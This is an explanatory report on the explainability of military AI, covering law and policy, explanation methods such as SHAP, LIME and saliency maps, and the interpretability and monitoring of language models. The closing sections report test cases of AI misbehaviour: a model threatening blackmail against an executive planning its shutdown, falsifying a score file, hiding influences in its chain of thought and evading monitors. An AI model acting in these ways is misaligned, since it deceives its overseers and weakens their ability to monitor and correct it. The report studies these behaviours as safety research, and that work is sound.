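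Learned systems also change after the review. Directive 3000.09 requires a new senior review of an approved autonomous weapon if its algorithms, targets or surroundings become substantially different from those the officials approved. Article 36 does not specify when a weapon needs a new review. Lawyers disagree about whether it covers decision support systems, since software that recommends a target is not obviously a means or method of warfare.

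Article 57 applies to each attack and binds the people who plan it or decide on it. They must do "everything feasible to verify" that the target is military, choose weapons and tactics that minimize civilian harm, and refrain from attacking if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the military advantage. They must call off the attack if the target turns out to be civilian. States commonly take "feasible" to mean what is practicable in the circumstances at the time. The core of these duties is also customary law, so it binds the United States too. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) notes that existing humanitarian law applies to autonomous weapons.

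None of this creates a duty to explain a model. A commander who doubted the detector's box at the edge of the wood could send the drone back to look from another angle, or ask a patrol what was there. If the patrol saw a launcher, the commander would have verified the target and might never learn why the detector scored it 0.93. The law requires evidence about the vehicle, so a heat map centred on the cylinder, which is evidence about the network, would contribute less.

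When a model's output is the main evidence, an explanation can still matter to whether a commander has complied, because the commander has to judge how far to rely on that output. A record of the model's performance in similar conditions may be enough, but without one, an explanation may be the only other guide. What is feasible also depends on the available tools. If staff can see the date of the newest image with one click, they will struggle to argue that checking it was impracticable. The UN mission that faulted US forces over Minab applied this standard of feasible verification.

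The International Committee of the Red Cross has come closest to making explanation a legal requirement. In 2021 it recommended a ban on autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot sufficiently "understand, predict and explain". Even under this recommendation, people would have to be able to explain only the weapon's effects, which is less demanding than explaining the inner workings of a model. The committee is concerned that users who cannot predict or limit those effects will struggle to comply with the rules that protect civilians.

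Current law requires a state to be able to foresee a weapon's effects and requires its forces to check their targets. Explanation is one way to do both. There is a separate dispute over whether testing alone can make the effects foreseeable enough.

### The UN talks and the REAIM summits

Existing law does not mention explanation, so supporters of requiring it have tried to write it into new rules. The main forum is a group of government experts that meets in Geneva under the 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. The group's task for its 2026 sessions is to formulate, by consensus, elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature" (United Nations, 2026), so the result could be a treaty or only guidance.

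Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal* (2026) urged delegates to preserve a draft's provisions for autonomous weapons to be "predictable, reliable, traceable, and explainable". American and Russian diplomats then secured deletions at the end of the session, which closed on 4 September. According to the Washington Post's sources, as relayed by RTVI, the requirements for predictable and reliable operation were removed in about the last fifteen hours, along with a clause on ethical considerations and a requirement that a human check AI-selected targets before a strike. The Ukrainian agency UNN's *The United States and Russia have relaxed rules for combat AI* lists the same deletions. Neither account mentions "traceable" or "explainable", so it is unclear what happened to those words.

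The loss of "predictable" may matter more, since existing law most plainly needs predictability. The deletion of "reliable" is harder to understand, because President Trump had made reliability compulsory for American systems three months earlier. The US delegation may have objected less to the properties than to an international rule about them. Le Poidevin reported for Reuters during the talks that the US preferred guidelines to a binding treaty, on the ground that humanitarian law already provides a framework.

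Citizen Digital's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* reports that 128 countries still agreed to the text. According to Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026), the text affirms that compliance with international law requires human control and judgement, and includes restrictions on systems that cannot comply. In November the treaty's members gave the experts two more years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026) reports that the Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate a treaty and repeated its call for a ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons and on those that directly target people.

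The summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) cover more than weapons, but their declarations are voluntary. The Blueprint for Action from the 2024 Seoul summit is unusually direct about explanation, stating that relevant personnel should be able to "adequately understand, explain, trace and trust" what military AI produces, which would include the output of Maven or a chatbot. About 60 countries, including the United States, endorsed the blueprint. According to CIGI's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*, China, Israel, Russia and the United States all refused to sign the joint declaration at the third summit, in Spain. This group includes several of the states with the most advanced military AI.

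### No measurable threshold

Directive 3000.09 makes the under secretary for research and engineering responsible for overseeing "minimum thresholds of risk and reliability" for autonomy in weapons. It requires no similar thresholds for explanation, but it does require the under secretary and the chief digital and AI officer to work out "concrete, testable requirements" for the ethical principles, which is itself difficult.

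None of the other texts sets a minimum score for the faithfulness of an explanation, a share of outputs that someone must be able to explain, or a test of understanding that operators must pass. The software instruction comes closest to setting such a standard because it requires a record, but that requirement concerns traceability.

| Text | Who must do what | Force | Limits and escape words |
|---|---|---|---|
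| US ethical principles (2020) | Pentagon staff must understand and document AI | Policy | "Appropriate", "relevant personnel" |
| Directive 3000.09 (2023) | Weapon designers must use technology and data that staff can explain | Binds the Pentagon; update overdue | "Appropriate", "relevant personnel"; weapons only |
| NSPM-11 (2026) | National security bodies must adopt reliable, robust, steerable and controllable AI | Presidential order; creates no enforceable rights | Does not mention explanation |
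| Pentagon software instruction (2026) | Development teams must record AI models, versions and datasets | Binds the Pentagon | "Significant" datasets; AI-assisted software development only |
| NATO principles (2021, kept in 2024) | Allies must make AI understandable and transparent | Political commitment | "Appropriately" |
| UK principles (2022) and JSP 936 (2024) | Defence staff must understand systems and outputs | Binds the ministry | "Appropriately"; audit of outputs can suffice |
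| EU AI Act (2024) | No duties for purely military systems | Binding law | Military exemption |
| Article 36 (1977) | States must review the legality of new weapons | Binds parties to the Protocol | No set method; may not cover decision support |
| Article 57 (1977) | Attack planners must verify targets and limit civilian harm | Treaty; core duties also customary | "Feasible" |
| REAIM Seoul blueprint (2024) | Personnel should be able to explain and trace outputs | Voluntary | "Adequately", "relevant personnel" |
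| UN experts' text (2026) | States must keep human control and judgement | Not yet an instrument | Legal status undecided |

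## How do the main explanation methods work, and where do they fail?

DARPA's programme on explainable AI pursued three broad strategies, according to Gunning and Aha. The first was to choose a type of model that people can read. The second was to alter a neural network so that it learned features with recognisable meanings, or generated an explanation alongside each output. The third was to leave the network unchanged, experiment on it from outside and build a simpler model of its behaviour. Most methods now in common use start from a finished network, so their explanations are post hoc and may not be faithful to how the network works.

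### Models people can read

A rule list is an ordered series of if-then statements in which the first one that applies decides the result. It is as readable as a short decision tree, and it is a faithful explanation because it is the model itself.

Size limits this approach, since nobody can follow a tree with thousands of branches. The rules also need inputs people understand, such as a vehicle's length, but a drone supplies pixels. If a neural network has to measure each vehicle first, the analyst can read the rules but not the process that produced the measurements.

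Control policies can also be partly readable. Oregon State University's team in the DARPA programme had engineers write an ordinary program with "choice points", which reinforcement learning filled in. For a patrol drone, an engineer might write the rule for returning when fuel runs low and leave the choice of search pattern to a trained network. A tester could check the fuel rule line by line. For the learned choices, the team planned to train a second network to extract a small set of features from the first, which experts would describe in words. Those descriptions would be interpretations and could be wrong.

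Charles River Analytics' *Explainable AI* describes a related approach called neural program policies. The company, a US defence research contractor, has used it in DARPA-funded work on drone swarms in cities and to predict and track the movements of ships. It calls the resulting agents "explainable-by-construction", but gives no figures for their performance or how well operators understood them.

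### Heat maps over images

The simplest heat map measures how much the score would change if each pixel became slightly brighter or darker:

importance of pixel i = |∂score / ∂xᵢ|

This quantity is a gradient, which the computer finds by working backwards through the network, as it does in training. Plain gradients are often noisy, and they can be misleadingly small when the evidence is so strong that slight changes don't affect the score. SmoothGrad reduces the noise by averaging the maps from many copies of the image, each with random speckle added. Integrated Gradients addresses the misleadingly small values by adding up the gradients as a blank image fades into the real one.

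Grad-CAM works near the end of the network, where the image has shrunk to a coarse grid of detected features. It weights each feature by its influence on the score, adds them up and stretches the result back over the image. On a 7-by-7 grid, each cell covers 32 by 32 pixels of a standard 224-pixel image, so the map could single out one end of a vehicle but not a small fitting.

Occlusion software covers one patch of the image, runs the detector again, records how far the score falls, and moves on to the next patch. Repeating this across the image is too slow for an analyst with a queue of images. In *Does Explainability Transfer?*, Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues (2026) measured an average of 11 seconds per image for occlusion and 0.03 seconds for Grad-CAM.

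All these maps show which pixels influenced the network's output, but not what the network detected in them. If a map highlights the cylinder, the detector may be responding to its shape, its shadow or its colour.

### Local approximation with LIME

LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) needs no access to the network's internals. It explains one output by fitting a simple formula to the model's behaviour around that output. For the launcher detector, the steps would be:

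1. Divide the image into regions of similar colour and texture.
2. Make many copies, each with a random selection of regions blanked out.
3. Run the detector on every copy and record the scores.
4. Fit a formula that adds up a number for each region present, giving more weight to copies that resemble the original.
5. Report the regions with the largest numbers.

Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, write the fitting step as a search for the formula g that makes this sum as small as possible:

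Σ π(x′) [f(x′) − g(x′)]² + Ω(g)

Here f is the detector, x′ is one of the altered copies, π(x′) is its closeness to the original and Ω(g) is a penalty for complexity. The formula describes the detector only near this one image and may be useless for the next vehicle. Because the copies are random, a second run on the same vehicle can also give a somewhat different answer.

### Shapley values and the launcher detector

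SHAP (Shapley additive explanations) divides a score among the cues that produced it. It borrows a rule that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised in the 1950s for sharing a team's winnings among players who contribute more together than alone. The share of cue i is:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of cues other than i, including the empty set. Here n is the number of cues, |S| is the number in S, and v(S) is the score when only the cues in S are present. The second bracket is how much the score changes when cue i is added to S. The first bracket weights that change so that the result is an average over every order in which the cues could be added.

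Suppose the launcher detector gives another vehicle a score of 0.9, and testers suspect that two cues affect the score: a tube shape on the vehicle, and the fences and hangars of a known base around it. They edit each cue out of the image and run the detector again.

| Cues present | Score |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.2 |
| Tube only | 0.5 |
| Base only | 0.4 |
| Both | 0.9 |

With two cues there are only two possible orders, so each weight is one half:

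tube = ½ (0.5 − 0.2) + ½ (0.9 − 0.4) = 0.4

base = ½ (0.4 − 0.2) + ½ (0.9 − 0.5) = 0.3

The shares add up to 0.7, which is the rise from 0.2 to 0.9. The tube alone adds 0.3 and the base alone adds 0.2. Having both adds a further 0.2, which the rule splits equally between them.

The testers now know that the detector relies heavily on location. The analyst sees only boxes that score above 0.8, so she would not see this tube if the vehicle stood away from a known base. She might see a lorry carrying pipes through the base if its load looked enough like a launch tube.

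The calculation cannot show whether relying on location is sound. Location is good evidence if the enemy keeps its launchers at bases, and a human analyst would use it too. But if the enemy disperses them when war begins, the detector will fail when the commander needs it. Testers would have to learn what the enemy does from intelligence and from images of launchers away from bases.

The shares also depend on what replaces a missing cue. If the testers fill the space around the vehicle with open country in summer, which dominates the training images, the scores might become 0.3 with neither cue, 0.8 with the tube only, 0.4 with the base only and 0.9 with both. The tube's share would then rise to 0.5 and the base's would fall to 0.1, although the detector is the same. In the original example, occlusion would instead credit the tube with 0.5 and the base with 0.4, because it counts their joint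 effect twice. *GRANITE* (2026) attributes disagreement between methods of this type to these two choices, how to fill in missing features and how to count joint effects.

Calculating exact shares quickly becomes impractical as the number of cues grows. Twenty cues have more than a million combinations, so SHAP software usually estimates the shares from a sample of them. One common version, KernelSHAP, fits a formula to altered copies of the input, as LIME does, but uses weights derived from Shapley's rule.

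### Counterfactuals and examples

A counterfactual explanation describes a small change that would have produced a different output. The vehicle that scored 0.9 would have scored 0.4 without the tube, or 0.5 away from the base, and either change would have prevented the alert. Both counterfactuals are true, but a supplier who wanted the detector to look sensible could show the customer only the one about the tube. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) notes that even a single method can return several explanations for the same case. Methods also differ on what counts as the smallest change. For images, the change may also be one that no real scene could contain.

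Explanation by example shows past cases instead of a list of cues. The analyst might see the three training images that the detector treats as most similar to the vehicle by the wood. If all three show launchers on churned ground, she has reason to look at the ground. But these similar images may not have caused the output. Carnegie Mellon University's team worked on the harder problem of identifying which parts of the training data had most influenced a control policy, which would also help with traceability.

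Rutgers University and GE Healthcare used examples to explain a model that detects collapsed lungs, a common battlefield injury. Their software chose the X-rays that would best teach a radiologist how the model decides. According to Turek, radiologists in a user study were better at predicting the model's answer than the patient's condition. They had learned how the model behaves, including its mistakes, which is useful for deciding when to overrule it. This result does not show whether that knowledge improves their decisions.

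### Explaining a policy by its expected rewards

A heat map of one camera frame would say little about why a drone abandoned a mission, because the policy chose that action for its future consequences. Many reinforcement-learning systems estimate the total reward they expect from each action available to them. If engineers define the reward as a sum of named parts, they can train the system to estimate each part separately:

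Q(s, a) = Q₁(s, a) + Q₂(s, a) + … + Qₖ(s, a)

Q is the expected total reward for taking action a in situation s, and Q₁ to Qₖ are the parts. An invented surveillance drone with three parts might produce these estimates:

| Action | Images collected | Fuel used | Risk of loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continue | +8 | −4 | −6 | −2 |
| Turn back | +1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |

The drone turns back because the total for turning back is one point higher. It gives up seven points for images, but saves three for fuel and five for risk. An operator at a debrief could see that a slightly lower risk estimate would have kept the drone on its course. The same figures would help a developer who thought the reward undervalued the images.

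This only works if the engineers split the reward before or during training. Oregon State's design let programmers label types of reward, which training then built into the networks. An engineer who receives a finished policy may have no reward to split. The figures are also the system's own estimates, learned mostly in a simulator, and the real risk may have been far lower. They don't show which radar signal or shape on the ground led to the estimate of −6, so the operator may still need a heat map or similar tool.

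### Heat maps of a scrambled network

A network whose weights are replaced with random numbers can no longer recognise anything, so a faithful heat map should change completely. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) tested this on several image classifiers by randomising the weights layer by layer, starting at the output, and comparing the maps before and after.

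Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed the test. Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed because their maps stayed the same however much of the network the researchers randomized. Guided Backpropagation discards negative signals on the way back through the network, and Guided Grad-CAM combines it with Grad-CAM. Integrated Gradients gave a mixed result. After several groups of layers had been randomized, its map still showed the outline of a bird, but the way it marked pixels as for or against the answer no longer bore any relation to the original.

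In a second experiment, the researchers trained networks on images with shuffled labels. The networks memorised more than 95 per cent of these labels but did no better than chance on new images. Guided Backpropagation still highlighted most of a handwritten digit, as if the network had learned to recognise it. Adebayo and colleagues compare the maps that failed with the output of an edge detector, a simple image filter that involves no trained model. A crisp outline of a launcher would probably reassure an analyst even if the detector had learned nothing.

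*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) disputes part of this. On purpose-made images with more than one object, only one of which determined the label, Guided Backpropagation highlighted the right object and passed. Its original failure may therefore be partly due to the choice of images. The test is still worth running, because a method that fails it on the images a military actually uses should not be trusted on them. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) adapts both experiments to models that draw boxes around objects, as the launcher detector does. A tester with access to the weights could run the first experiment without training anything. A pass is weaker evidence than a failure, because a method can pass both tests and still be uninformative for the task at hand, as *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out.

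These experiments are several years old, and image models have changed since. Most of the early tests used convolutional networks, which build up a picture from small neighbouring areas. Many newer models are vision transformers, which cut the image into patches and compare every patch with the others. Nishankar and colleagues ran 13 heat-map methods on eight models of both types, using everyday photographs, and ranked the methods by how often the hottest point fell on the object. A method's rank on one model poorly predicted its rank on another. The average correlation between rankings was 0.35, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation.

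They also measured how much of each map's total heat fell within the object's exact outline. No method put more than 60 per cent there, compared with 18 per cent for a random map. Grad-CAM managed 58 per cent on an older convolutional network but only 27 per cent on one newer transformer. A military that upgraded its detector could therefore lose a good explanation method without noticing. Choosing a larger model would not reliably help, according to *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (2026).

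A map can still be faithful if it shows heat outside the object. If the launcher detector relies on churned earth, a faithful map should highlight the earth. Some faithfulness tests avoid this problem by measuring the model's response. In an insertion test, the software starts with a blurred image and restores the regions in the order the map ranks them. If the ranking is right, the model's score should climb quickly.

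Such measures also have problems. One widely used measure, faithfulness correlation, blanks out random sets of pixels and checks whether the model's score falls most when the explanation map rates those pixels as important. Nishankar and colleagues found that, with its standard settings, this measure could not distinguish between the methods. Every average lay between −0.07 and 0.09, and results for single images varied far more. Such a score would therefore be almost meaningless in a supplier's tender.

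*Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) makes some progress with an image model designed so that the role of each patch is easier to read. The model's maps did change substantially when the researchers randomised its weights.

### Models built to fool LIME and SHAP

Both LIME and SHAP depend on altered copies of the input, which often look unlike any real data. Slack and colleagues exploited this by building a model that first classified each input as real or artificial. It discriminated on real inputs and gave unbiased outputs on artificial ones. They tested this on data about reoffending, violent crime and credit, with classifiers that decided purely by race or sex. They report that the standard versions of LIME and SHAP did not flag these attributes as important.

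A defence ministry that can only send inputs to a supplier's model and read its outputs could be deceived in the same way as the auditor. The explanation can also mislead when nobody intends to deceive. The launcher detector never saw images with grey rectangles in training, so its response to a partly blanked image may be a poor guide to its response to real vehicles.

*SHLIME* (2025) tries to defeat this attack by combining LIME with SHAP. *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* (Rawal, Delaney and colleagues, 2026) shows that the attack can also cause false explanations to score highly on common measures of explanation quality. The paper proposes an alternative measure, AXE, which makes no artificial copies. AXE takes the cues that an explanation names as most important, finds real cases that are similar on those cues alone, and checks whether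 the model gave them the same answer. If the model did not, the explanation probably named the wrong cues. AXE detected the attack every time in the paper's experiments, but these used tabular data. It would be harder to apply to images, where a single pixel means little.

*Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a survey, cites a proof that a dishonest owner can present an unfair model as fair when the auditor relies on post hoc explanations, even if the model's predictions are public. The proof does not apply to an auditor who inspects the model directly. The right to examine the weights and training data may therefore be more useful to a military buyer than any explanation the supplier provides.

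### When methods disagree

For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists who used explanation methods at work. Of these, 21 had often seen two methods explain the same output differently. The researchers then compared six methods on four datasets and found that they often disagreed. When 24 data scientists were shown pairs of conflicting explanations, in 86 per cent of responses they either used an arbitrary rule, such as choosing a favourite method, or said they did not know how to choose.

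Explanation methods still disagree about the same prediction. Rawal and colleagues used four methods to explain one network's prediction that a patient had diabetes. Plain gradients ranked family history as the most important factor, while SHAP ranked blood glucose first. SHAP treated body mass index as evidence against diabetes, whereas LIME and Integrated Gradients treated it as evidence for it. *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model Method Pair* (2026) cites theoretical work showing that no single method of this kind can describe every model faithfully, so a better algorithm is unlikely to end the disagreement.

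Two models that make the same predictions can still get different explanations. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (Thackshanaramana, 2026) compared pairs of models that gave identical answers, across 24 datasets. In 35 per cent of comparisons, SHAP ranked the cues substantially differently for the two models. Disagreement was greatest between models of different types, such as a decision tree and a linear formula. The paper is a preprint by a single researcher, who presents the result as a problem for auditors. But two models can reach the same answer by different routes, and their explanations ought to differ when they do. Rawal and colleagues make this a requirement for a good explanation. One launcher detector might rely on tubes and another on bases, and a buyer would want to know which cue each one used before the enemy moved its launchers.

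Disagreement between explanation methods on the same model is harder to justify, although *XALIGN* (2026) argues that it can provide insight. If one method points to the tube and another to the base, the tester has two hypotheses about what the detector relies on. She can test them by running the detector on pictures of tubes away from bases and of bases without tubes.

One DARPA project worked this way to find poisoned classifiers, whose training someone has tampered with so that they make mistakes whenever a hidden trigger, such as a coloured patch, appears. Carnegie Mellon's tool helped a person identify possible triggers and test them on the model. Turek reports that, as of September 2020, a person using the tool did better than automated detectors alone. The person did not have to trust the explanation, because the test would show whether it was right.

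This fits the view in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, a study by the Swedish defence research agency (FOI), that methods for explaining deep learning are useful mainly to developers looking for bugs. FOI wanted more research before concluding that these methods help operators or ensure that systems follow the law. The field was young when FOI wrote the study, but experiments since then give operators little new reason to trust a heat map that nobody has checked.

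### Does a readable model have to be less accurate?

If post hoc explanations are this unreliable, a readable model looks attractive, but the usual objection is that it would make more mistakes. DARPA's notional chart of this trade-off illustrates what many researchers believed in about 2016, not how much accuracy a readable model would lose on any particular task.

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, has been the best-known critic of this belief. She argues that people should not use opaque models for high-stakes decisions when a readable one will do. She says any explanation of an opaque model must be wrong somewhere, because an explanation that matched the model perfectly could replace it. She also argues that for tables of data with meaningful columns, a carefully built simple model is often about as accurate as a complex one. Many different models may fit such data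 almost equally well, so there is a good chance that at least one is readable.

FOI takes the opposite view of the systems it studied, saying that the processes they model are often too complex for readable alternatives. Krishna and colleagues also accept that deep networks are often more accurate than simpler models. These positions conflict less than they seem to, because the better choice depends heavily on the type of data. Rudin's case is strong for software that scores people on phone records and changes of address, as Lavender reportedly does, because each input has a meaning and the consequences of an error are grave. Her case is weaker for drone images, where a short list of rules about pixels would recognise almost nothing. Image models with more readable designs exist, but a buyer would need to see them compared with an ordinary network on military images.

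In principle, a defence ministry could easily compare a readable model with an opaque one by training both on the same data and testing them on the same unseen cases, including some from unfamiliar terrain. If the readable model were two points less accurate than the opaque one in familiar conditions, the ministry might still prefer it, because testers could see that it relied on location and correct this before an enemy exploited it.

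Explanation methods can sometimes raise accuracy. *Guided Zoom* (Bargal, Zunino and colleagues, 2018) uses them to check a network's answers automatically. It takes the network's leading candidates for an image, say three similar aircraft, and uses a heat map to find the patch that best supports each one. A second network, trained on such patches from correctly classified images, scores how closely each patch resembles the usual evidence for that aircraft. The system then blacks out the patch, finds the next best evidence and repeats the check, and finally combines all the scores into an answer.

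Turek reports that this raised accuracy from 87.5 to 88.9 per cent on a public set of 100 aircraft variants, which is roughly 40 more correct answers on about 3,000 test images. The gain on birds was larger, from 82.3 to 85 per cent. Some of the improvement may come from having a second network examine a magnified detail, rather than from checking the first network's reasons. The system also didn't explain anything to a person, so its results don't show whether an analyst would understand the detector better.

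DARPA is now trying to combine the two kinds of model. Its CLARA programme invited proposals by April 2026 for systems that join machine learning to automated reasoning, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *DARPA seeks high-assurance artificial intelligence proposals under CLARA program*. Automated reasoning derives conclusions from explicit rules, so a person or another program can check each step, but it works poorly on large and messy problems. The first group of projects is to develop the theory and open-source software for combining the two. A second group is to build a shared library that lets the results work together and traces explanations from end to end. Suggested uses include planning courses of action, treating patients with several conditions and managing supply chains.

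In a planning tool of this kind, a network might estimate how long a convoy would take on each road, and a set of rules might reject any plan that left a unit without fuel. A planner could trace a rejection to the rule and the estimate behind it, but not the reason for the estimate, because the network would still be opaque. A wrong estimate would therefore lead to a wrong plan even if the rules were applied correctly. DARPA is asking for explainability in the whole system, so teams will have to deal with the network's opacity. Each project can receive up to $2 million for a 15-month first phase and an optional nine-month second phase, so final results are unlikely before 2028.

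## Can language models and AI agents be explained well enough?

Heat maps and Shapley values explain one output of one model. A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, so even a short intelligence summary consists of hundreds of outputs. Explaining each one would not tell an analyst why the model reached its conclusion. An AI agent also runs searches, uses tools and keeps notes. According to DARPA's *AI Forge*, a research agenda from June 2026, the problem with agents is now to explain why the system chose a whole series of actions, rather than to explain a single token.

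Suppose an intelligence unit connects an agent to the invented launcher detector. The agent searches old reports, requests satellite images and writes notes, and after 60 steps it recommends the vehicle by the wood as a target. At step 12 it had read a patrol's report of a "possible launcher" and written "launcher" in its notes. Every later step was reasonable given those notes. An explanation of step 60 would be that a patrol had seen a launcher there, which faithfully describes the agent's notes but misstates the patrol's report. To catch the error, the person checking the recommendation needs to find step 12, where the agent dropped the word "possible".

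### A model's account of itself

If the analyst asked the agent why it recommended the vehicle, it would probably reply with a clear and sensible paragraph, because language models learn from huge amounts of text in which people give reasons. But nothing checks this paragraph against the calculations behind the recommendation.

Many models also write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. This is usually better evidence than an explanation written afterwards, because the model generates its answer partly from it, but it can still omit things that influenced the answer. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026), a Brazilian magazine article, describes an experiment from April 2025 in which researchers at Anthropic gave two models test questions with hints about the answer. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's chain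 of thought mentioned the hint in 25 per cent of cases on average, and DeepSeek R1's in 39 per cent. When the researchers then rewarded the models for choosing wrong answers that matched the hints, the models often wrote false justifications instead of mentioning the hint.

These figures may exaggerate the problem. Exame also cites a July 2026 paper in which Kerem Zaman and Shashank Srivastava show that a hint can influence the written steps even if the model never mentions it. For some models, more than half of the explanations that failed the hint test were faithful by other measures. But an unmentioned influence is still a problem for a military user. If the analyst's request mentioned that the commander expected launchers near the wood, that remark might sway the agent, and an explanation that cited only the patrol report and the images would hide its influence.

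### Studying internal mechanisms

As a language model processes text, it represents each token as a vector, a long list of numbers that successive layers update. Researchers look for features, which are patterns in these numbers that correspond to a concept such as "France". They also try to trace circuits, which are groups of connected features that carry out a task. A feature may accompany a result without causing it, so researchers use causal interventions, in which they alter the feature and check whether the output changes as they predicted.

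Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, used a new method, the Jacobian lens, on Anthropic's Claude models. The lens shows which words a pattern of internal activity tends to make the model produce, either immediately or later in the text. For each layer ℓ, the researchers calculate a matrix, or table of numbers:

J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t

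Here h_ℓ,t is the vector at layer ℓ for the token at position t, and h_final,t′ is the vector at the last layer for that token or a later one. The derivative measures how much a small change in the first vector shifts the second. The researchers average it over positions and over 1,000 different texts, so that the result reflects the model's general tendencies and not the details of one text. They can then turn the activity at any layer into a ranked list of words:

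lens(h_ℓ) = softmax(W_U · norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ))

J_ℓ h_ℓ is an estimate of what the activity will contribute to the last layer, and norm rescales the estimate. W_U is the model's own table for converting a final vector into a score for each token, and softmax turns the scores into shares that add up to 1.

One test prompt was "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". Partway through the model's layers, the lens showed "spider", which appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a shorter account of the research, reports that when the researchers replaced the "spider" pattern with "ant", the model answered 6 instead of 8. Replacing "France" with "China" changed the model's answers about the country's capital, language, continent and currency to the correct ones for China. This is stronger evidence than a heat map, because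 the researchers changed the supposed cause and observed the effect they expected.

The patterns the lens identifies cover only a few dozen concepts at a time and account for less than a tenth of the model's internal activity. When the researchers removed them, the model could barely reason in several steps, but it still wrote fluently and answered multiple-choice questions about as well as before. In another test, they gave the model a Spanish passage and replaced its internal pattern for "Spanish" with the one for "French". The model then named the language as French but continued the passage in fluent Spanish, so it was evidently using information about the language that the change had not affected. A tester who finds nothing suspicious with the lens therefore cannot conclude that nothing is wrong.

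The lens can still be useful in an audit. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 acted as an email assistant with an opportunity to blackmail an executive who planned to shut it down. The model never threatened blackmail, but the lens showed "fake" and "fictional" before it had written anything. When Anthropic suppressed the patterns linked to these words, the model sometimes did threaten blackmail. It may have behaved well partly because of signs that the scenario was artificial, and a tester who read only its output would have missed this. The lens also showed "injection" and "fake" as a model read search results that contained an attempt to manipulate it. A similar method might one day warn an intelligence unit about instructions hidden in a document.

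Gurnee and colleagues say that the lens captures the underlying structure only approximately. In its basic form it finds only concepts that correspond to a single token, so finding "mobile missile launcher" would require extending the method. The results for about the first third of the layers are mostly noise. People also have to interpret the words it produces. While Claude Opus 4.6 was falsifying a score file in another test, the lens showed "realistic". Anthropic thinks this probably reflected an intention to make the data look plausible, but one word cannot establish that. Using the lens also requires the model's weights, which a military customer may not have.

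OpenAI already uses a simpler method of this type in its routine monitoring. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that the company uses activation probes to spot patterns in a model's internal activity. A probe is typically a small classifier that engineers train on examples of the activity they want to detect. It can raise an alarm quickly, but it may miss a problem unlike those examples, and the alarm does not show its cause.

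### Reading the chain of thought

A model's chain of thought is usually in ordinary language, so people can read it without special tools, and another model can check thousands of such chains. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) recommended investing in such monitoring, but warned that it misses some misbehaviour and that changes in how companies build models could make it less useful. OpenAI's results with its GPT-6 Astra model suggest that such changes are now making it less useful.

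OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) explains how the company measures monitorability, or how well an observer can work out what a model did. Astra performs a task, and a second model, the monitor, answers a question about it. The question may be whether a hint changed Astra's answer, which steps Astra took, or whether it cheated. The monitor sees the chain of thought, the actions and final answers, or the full record. Its score depends on two rates, which OpenAI combines in a measure called g-mean²:

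g-mean² = share of real cases caught × share of innocent cases cleared

A monitor that flagged everything would score zero, and so would one that flagged nothing.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with Astra on 3 September, reports that Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The system card attributes most of the decline to shorter chains of thought, some almost empty, that leave out evidence the monitor needs. The gap mostly closes when both models write long chains of thought, but Astra still remained harder to monitor in two sets of tests. In these tests, researchers changed something in the task that shifted Astra's answers, but its chain of thought gave a rationale that appeared independent of the change.

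Monitors given only actions and final answers did better with Astra than with Sol. Part of this improvement is real, because in some tests Astra's final answers more often acknowledged what had influenced them. But in another test the monitors scored higher because Astra hid a violation less skilfully than Sol did, and a later model might hide it better.

A chain of thought is also weaker evidence if the model can shape it on request. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* reports that the models available in March 2026 rarely could. OpenAI tests this by asking a model to follow a rule while it reasons, such as writing only in lower-case letters. Among chains of thought between 750 and 1,250 tokens long, GPT-5.5 followed the rule in 1.7 per cent of cases, Sol in 16.1 per cent and Astra in 60.9 per cent.

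OpenAI treats this ability as an early warning, although obeying a rule about letters is not deception. When testers told Astra to evade monitoring, it sometimes succeeded. OpenAI found no sign that Astra could hide the reasoning for a difficult task inside unrelated text, so the danger may be limited mostly to tasks that need little reasoning. In a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks, Astra also received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. This is encouraging, but fewer flags are less reassuring when a model has become harder to monitor.

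Reading the chain of thought can make a monitor miss more violations. Exame reports a simulation by the UK's AI Security Institute in which one OpenAI model, GPT-6.2 Astra, monitored another, GPT-6 Astra. The monitor missed 19 per cent of the records that contained violations when it saw only a log of actions, and 51 per cent when it also saw the full chain of thought. OpenAI did not publish the number of records or explain the result, so the exact figures deserve caution. The institute warns that models from the same family may share blind spots.

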